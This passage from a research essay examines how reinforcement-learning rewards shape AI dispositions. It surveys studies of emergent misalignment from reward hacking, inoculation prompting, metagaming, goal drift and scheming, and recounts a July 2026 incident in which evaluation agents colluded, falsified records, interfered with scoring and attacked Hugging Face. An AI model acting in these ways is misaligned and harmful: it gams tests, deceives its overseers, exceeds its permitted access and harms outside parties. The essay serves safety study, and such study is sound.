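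Ordinary safety training, which used chat-style prompts, made the model behave well in tests that resembled chats, but the model still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it acted through tools. The CoinRun result suggests this happened because, when every safety prompt is a chat, a model earns the same reward whether it learns to behave well everywhere or only in chats. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the hacking in the first place.

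How often hacking spreads like this is uncertain. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. With the hacks described in the prompt, all four learned to hack. With knowledge from documents alone, only the two Olmo models did. The table shows how often those two misbehaved afterward, in two runs each:

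| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Misaligned answers to open-ended questions | Misaligned answers about its own attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Most of the misbehavior came from one test, in which a trading assistant could gain influence by fabricating a violation by a human manager. The smaller model's result is also less certain, because a control that could not hack during training became slightly more misaligned too. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorized the three hacks, which would make them less likely to change in other ways. A reader deleted all of one released model's reasoning, and it still hacked in all 20 samples, which supports this suspicion.

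OpenAI ran two of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on the late o3 checkpoint and found no broad misalignment and no case in which the model took on a malicious persona. But successful hacking had been rare in that training run, so there was less hacking behavior that could generalize into broader misalignment.

### Why permission changes what spreads

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a single line in the training prompt describing hacking as acceptable reduced the wider misalignment that followed by 75–90%, although the model still hacked almost every time. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

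Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that only a hack could pass. Models that learned to hack without permission became more misaligned on a set of ten measures. Models trained with a prompt that called hacking "aligned behavior in this case" also learned to hack, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

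The reward was the same with and without permission, so it alone can't explain the difference. The character account of Marks and colleagues, which fits the insecure-code results, would explain this one too. If pretraining associates cheating with bad character, rewarding cheating may reinforce the rest of that character unless the model has permission to cheat. The permission might also have tied any misbehavior to the training prompt, which was absent from the later tests. But the other runs also had an unusual training prompt, which included hints about the hacks, and their misbehavior still spread.

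Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterward the model defended this view in debates and judged its own hacks more favorably. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of those four runs having the four highest scores. The documents made the model more likely to disrupt monitoring even before reinforcement learning, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded the monitoring test.

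Documents created a new association more easily than they overrode an old one. In another experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When a model trained on these documents learned to hack, it also gave consequentialist answers to moral questions much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. This is the best evidence that learned associations help determine how far a rewarded disposition spreads.

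But inoculation doesn't always work. Golechha and colleagues tried it on Olmo 7B with unclear results, and on two tests misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. They suggest that weaker open models may not associate hacking with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does. If so, learning to hack would cause little broader misalignment for permission to prevent. Researchers would need to measure that association before training, because otherwise this explanation could fit almost any result.

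### o3 before and after safety training

OpenAI also compared the late o3 checkpoint, which had no safety training, with the deployed o3. It tested whether each version would falsify records, falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task, or deliberately do badly on questions when a high score would block its deployment. The table shows how often each version reasoned about graders or oversight outside the scenario (metagaming) and how often it took misaligned actions. OpenAI doesn't give comparable figures for actions in the coding test.

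| Test | Metagaming, late RL | Metagaming, deployed | Misaligned actions, late RL | Misaligned actions, deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Deliberately doing badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The large drops in the first row have two possible explanations. Training may have removed the disposition, so that o3 kept honest records because it had come to follow its developer's rules. Or o3 may have learned not to write down its thoughts about graders, but could still recognize the test and behave well because it had worked out that honesty would earn a better score. Both explanations predict low rates of metagaming and misaligned actions, and OpenAI says it is still working on how to tell them apart.

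The other two tests make it less plausible that either explanation holds in general. If training had removed o3's interest in graders, metagaming should have fallen everywhere. If training had taught o3 to hide that interest everywhere, o3 would not have written about graders in more than half of its responses to the other tests. The training seems to have changed o3's behavior only in certain situations. OpenAI suggests that a model can get through safety training by slightly changing its guess about what an environment rewards, which may be easier than learning to care about the intended rules. We would expect a reward-seeker to do the same.

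Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, though rarely. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample.

### Dispositions that resist harmful training

Safety training can also use reinforcement learning to build dispositions that are meant to last. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They later fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and measured how far its scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they gave the same harmful training to a model that had not yet had any of this reinforcement learning:

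| Evaluation | Fall without the earlier RL | Fall after RL on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training made medical advice much worse in both models, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the model trained for beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the beneficial traits were responsible, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning. A large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench a model's existing behavior. If so, it could also make bad behavior harder to remove.

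Their test of harmful prompts used a better comparison, a model with the same amount of standard reinforcement learning. A prompt asking for bad medical guidance lowered that model's average score by 0.251 and the beneficially trained model's by 0.119. A prompt asking for careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the beneficial training had not just made the model less responsive to prompts. In another control, the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and alignment scores did not improve significantly. The content of the reward therefore mattered, at least for the model's behavior before anyone tried to corrupt it.

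### Keeping an assigned goal

Agents may also lose a goal during a single long task, without any further training. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, asked agents to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while messages from stakeholders and the news urged them to favor the environment. They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget

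An agent with 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in environmental ones would score 0.2. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but seven models from 2025 stayed near zero.

However, several of the newer models kept drifting in the same direction when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Some of the remaining drift may reflect unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

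An agent's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions instead. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals reliably when it could reason first. The profit goal had come from the earlier prompt, and the models that kept pursuing it may have just been continuing the pattern in the transcript. But an observer who saw only the later steps might conclude that these models had a goal of their own, since they were overriding an instruction.

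In these experiments, a prompt assigned the goals, so the results don't measure how long a goal learned from reward would last. They do show that sticking to a goal under pressure is weak evidence of a deep commitment, because models that easily resisted persuasive messages could still stray from their goals when given a misleading history.

### Persistence, breadth and resistance to change

Persistence is whether a disposition lasts when nothing rewards its opposite, breadth is the range of situations and actions it affects, and resistance to change is how well it survives training that rewards its opposite. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that a disposition can have one of these properties without the others. They taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules and then rewarded it for breaking some of them.

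Researchers trained a model to follow rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer certain cheeses. They used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning until the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. Later reinforcement learning often eroded the preference for America, even when it did not reward the opposite preference. The preference for the cheeses, which came from the same original training, mostly survived.

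The researchers tested resistance by rewarding models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models that had learned the rules reached 60% after 60 steps and caught up by step 120. When the researchers also rewarded models for following the rules on other prompts during the same training, the rate rose more slowly but still reached 65% by step 120. A model that had never learned the rule against harm was slowed about as much as the others, so that rule did not cause the slowdown.

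Rewarding the models for hacking in coding environments likewise taught them to hack on new coding tasks, despite their rule against it. But on tasks unlike those environments, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words like "grateful", they still hacked about half as often as the original gpt-oss-20b did after the same training. The opposing reward had overcome the disposition on coding tasks and left part of it intact elsewhere. All these results come from one fairly small model and rewards that Khursheed and colleagues call deliberately artificial, so larger models may differ.

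A trained disposition can produce many kinds of harmful action but appear only in certain situations. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Yet it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a misaligned way to earn a high reward, so a developer who ran only ordinary alignment tests could easily have missed the harmful behavior.

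A model may retain a rule that no longer affects its actions. After the math training, 92% of the harmful answers from models that had learned Khursheed and colleagues' rules came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". For the original model, after the same training, the figure was only 34%. The rule-trained models had retained the information that they had rules, but had learned to reason around them.

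## Whether trained goals reach beyond a single task

A disposition can survive a lot of further training and still concern only the current task. For example, a coding agent might try to make the tests pass in every job but have no goal for what happens to the code an hour later. A beyond-episode goal, by contrast, concerns what happens after the period the reward covers.

Skill at long tasks doesn't show that a model has a goal extending beyond the task. A chess program may look twenty moves ahead, but nothing that happens after checkmate affects its choice of move. The curricula described earlier taught models to complete longer chains of steps, but the reward still depended only on the last answer. Conversely, an agent with a five-minute task could have a goal about events decades away. Scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the task, unlike reward-seeking.

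### What a reward can reach

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will fake good behavior during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith argues that training doesn't directly favor goals that extend beyond the episode. Suppose each episode lasts a month. An agent that ignores what its actions will cause three weeks from now loses reward, so training pushes it to look at least that far ahead. But nothing that happens after the month ends can affect how training updates the agent, so training can't penalize the agent for ignoring it. Training also penalizes an agent that gives up reward within the month because it cares about the distant future. The argument is the same whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year.

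Schemers avoid the penalty on distant goals by earning reward as a means to those goals. A distant goal is also not penalized if it never reduces reward. For example, if a model takes on a character with a lifelong project from its pretraining text and earns as much reward as it otherwise would, the reward will not remove the project.

Carlsmith thinks longer episodes probably make beyond-episode goals at least somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that a schemer may need not only a distant goal but also beliefs, habits of attention and rules of thumb suited to long-range planning, many of which long episodes would teach anyway. More speculatively, long episodes might lead a model to think more about what happens after they end, which would give it more opportunity to form goals about that period. He also has a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a whole year is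 more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but he doesn't know how to justify it.

These reasons are fairly weak. Planning well for next year helps with almost any goal, so learning to do it need not change which goal a model has. An unlimited goal may be simpler than one that stops after a month, but as Carlsmith notes, five minutes isn't clearly a simpler limit than a month, so simplicity gives no reason to expect longer episodes to make a difference. Longer episodes could even remove some long-range aims. If an agent quietly damages next week's work for a purpose of its own, training on one-day episodes will never penalize it, but training on month-long episodes can.

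Longer episodes can also make a model more dangerous even if its goals don't extend beyond the episode. In Carlsmith's example, a reward-seeker trained on month-long episodes would have an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase its reward within the month.

Developers may also train for distant results on purpose. They can't wait a year for each reward, since a run with as many steps as R1-Zero's would take 10,400 years. They could instead use short episodes and reward an agent when its work seems likely to raise profits next year. Carlsmith points out that this might produce a model that aims at next year's profits or one that aims to impress the evaluator. Because forecasts are less precise than results, an evaluator might also reward a plan that will make the company successful without noticing that it will harm many other people, and so instill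 a long-term goal the developers didn't intend.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task names a program and a vulnerability, and the agent must exploit it to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Some of the tasks are accidentally impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

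Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, studied agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

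The agents were trying to pass their tasks, and within an hour of the board's first message, one of them proposed a method for working out the flag for any task. Another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have just submitted their flags. Instead, they spent days on joint projects to make their solutions look legitimate. They tried to substitute easier target programs, falsify the records of their actions and interfere with the scoring.

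An agent that only wanted the flag would have stopped once it had one. These agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. Højmark and colleagues use this kind of dependence on beliefs about the grader to measure reward-seeking. The agents also worked hard to learn more about the scorer. Some arranged for information about the scoring process to reach the board after they submitted their answers. Wijk and colleagues trace the attack on Hugging Face to the same effort, since the agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records there.

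The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining the attack during the peak hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
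| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Sol tagged about 60% of the agents as mainly wanting to understand the scorer or see its code, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier run could help with either. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags carefully. They warn that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and Sol had taken part in the attack.

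### Agents that gave up their own runs

The agents learned much of what they knew from experiments that could end the run of the agent performing them. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash its environment and promised to report back, but never did. Within minutes, others warned that the damage was permanent. Some agents recruited volunteers, preferably those with little of their working budget left. One recruit promised to help, then asked for a two-hour delay. It appears to have gone ahead after another agent argued that the information would save hundreds.

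Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. Agents that had already seen their flags believed that the scorer would notice and fail them whatever they did next. One such agent agreed to an experiment even though it had a large budget left, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Suppose an agent estimates its own chance of passing at 2% and expects its experiment to raise 200 other agents' chances by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes to gain two for the others, so it needs to value another agent's pass only a hundredth as much as its own. The sacrifices are evidence of some concern for other agents, but that concern could be slight.

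Other agents declined. The agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer prepared to do so with its own submission, then backed out minutes before submitting. It put the risk of ruining its result above 10% and thought the board already had good enough evidence. Another refused to join the attack because it was malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. But ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

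### Why the agents helped one another

Reward-seeking within the episode explains why agents were preoccupied with the scorer and why the agent that backed out was cautious. It also fits the finding that agents often planned to fool the automated scorer but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. It doesn't explain why an agent would arrange to send information that could arrive only after its own run had ended. Helping would earn that agent no reward, even if it was sure to fail and so had nothing to lose.

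Reward-seeking must also have carried over from training, because OpenAI gave these models no training reward during the evaluation. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra argues that this is to be expected. A model that tried hard only when it believed it was in training would be useless, so its developer would keep training it until it tried hard elsewhere too.

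Perhaps the agents shared a goal, such as getting as many of them as possible to pass. This would explain why some volunteered, why they shared discoveries freely, and why the agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. But the agents still weighed their own chances against the benefit to others, and some ignored requests to wait. Only 21 of the 100 sampled agents mentioned helping others as a reason for joining the attack.

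Whether training would favor a shared goal depends on who gets the reward. Under GRPO, if two of the eight attempts in a group succeed, each failed attempt gets a score of −0.58. If an agent that fails helps a third attempt succeed, its own score drops to −0.77, so training would discourage helping. But if agents that work together share a reward, training would encourage helping. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that OpenAI's models may have had such a shared reward. OpenAI confirms that it trained them to collaborate through an official tool and that collaboration was beneficial in that training.

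Persuasion clearly played some part. A quarter of the sampled agents cited an assignment or a division of labor, and some volunteers agreed only under pressure. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the incident. A model trained to work with other agents might treat their requests much like instructions from a user. But agents turned down some requests, and persuasion can't explain why the first agents set up the board or why some began experiments that no one had asked for.

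The agents could also have been imitating cooperative roles from pretraining text. They wrote about altruism, "the collective" and "permadeath", a term from video games. But whistleblowers are common in fiction too, as loyal comrades are, and the investigators found no whistleblowers among the agents. Cotra recalls that the investigators at first couldn't tell whether the agents' talk of holds and vetoes was play-acting. When the investigators traced the projects from agent to agent, they found that the agents were in fact building on one another's results. Imitation may explain the agents' roles and vocabulary, but not their days of detailed work on a scorer's supposed rules.

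It seems most likely to us that a strong drive to get past the scorer combined with a trained readiness to work with other agents.

### What the investigators could not examine

The training data could help distinguish between these explanations, but training was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. They also couldn't rerun the research model, for example with solvable tasks or without messages from other agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied on Sol to read most of the material.

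OpenAI's review of the training found that cheating and attempts to probe computer systems in ways the task didn't allow had both increased over the runs that contributed to the research model. Some of the probing earned reward. In rare cases, agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training reinforced this too. In May, for example, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious forms increased sharply.

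Reward had therefore strengthened several parts of the July behavior. Cotra points out that reward can't have directly reinforced the whole plan, since the agents had never carried out such an attack in training. They must have combined trained habits with general planning. When one way of satisfying the scorer seemed closed, they tried others for days. This is much stronger evidence that agents find new means when blocked than the short experiments described earlier. The agents also overrode an instruction to use only the intended vulnerability, but some instructions can curb this disposition. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the prompt and software from its products could reduce attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

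The training record also helps determine whether the volunteers had beyond-episode goals. If OpenAI rewarded collaborating agents jointly, another agent's success was a result within the episode, and training directly rewarded pursuing it. If each agent earned only its own reward, the volunteers were pursuing something that training had never directly rewarded.

### Signs of long-term power-seeking

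Before the incident, METR had also looked for power-seeking in the company agents it assessed for its Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's summary in its *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR relied partly on incidents that companies had noticed and reported, so it could have missed a well-hidden case.

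The July incident isn't clear evidence that trained goals reach beyond a single task. The agents gained far more access than any of their tasks required, but they seem to have sought it mainly to get past the scorer. One of the main coordinators appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between it and the evaluation's target programs. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some just noted that their credentials had stopped working and waited. Agents seeking lasting power would have had more reason to protect their access and hide from people.

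Cotra is personally more worried. In the interview, she judges that the agents' motives were significantly closer to those that would drive an AI takeover than anything seen six months earlier. She recalls that typical cheating used to last minutes, and the most ambitious cases in the Frontier Risk Report lasted hours. The July projects ran for about five days, and some might have needed weeks to succeed. The agents also sought general capabilities without a specific plan for using them, and they made sacrifices for one another.

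These are good reasons to think such agents could do more harm, but the longer projects are weak evidence that the agents had more distant goals. OpenAI had given some agents enough budget to run for days on tasks they couldn't solve. An agent that wanted only to pass its current task would also have kept working for as long as it could.

### How far ahead trained goals look

The most useful evidence would be what an agent does after it succeeds. An agent that cares only about its task should stop, while one with a more distant goal might try to keep its access or influence. The incident can't provide this evidence, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. Many runs, including those of the attack's most important coordinators, also stopped together on July 12, probably before the agents could submit.

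A project can also last longer than any participant looks ahead. On July 19, agents running on a different model found and built on material the earlier agents had left behind. The earlier agents' work could have this effect even if they didn't care what would happen a week later.

One way to test Carlsmith's conjecture would be to train otherwise identical models on episodes of different lengths and compare how much they will give up for later results. None of the experiments described here did this. The incident shows that a model trained to be unusually persistent can pursue a passing score for several days and will sometimes help other agents after it can no longer pass. There is no good evidence yet that outcome reward has produced a goal spanning months or years, but few tests could have detected one.
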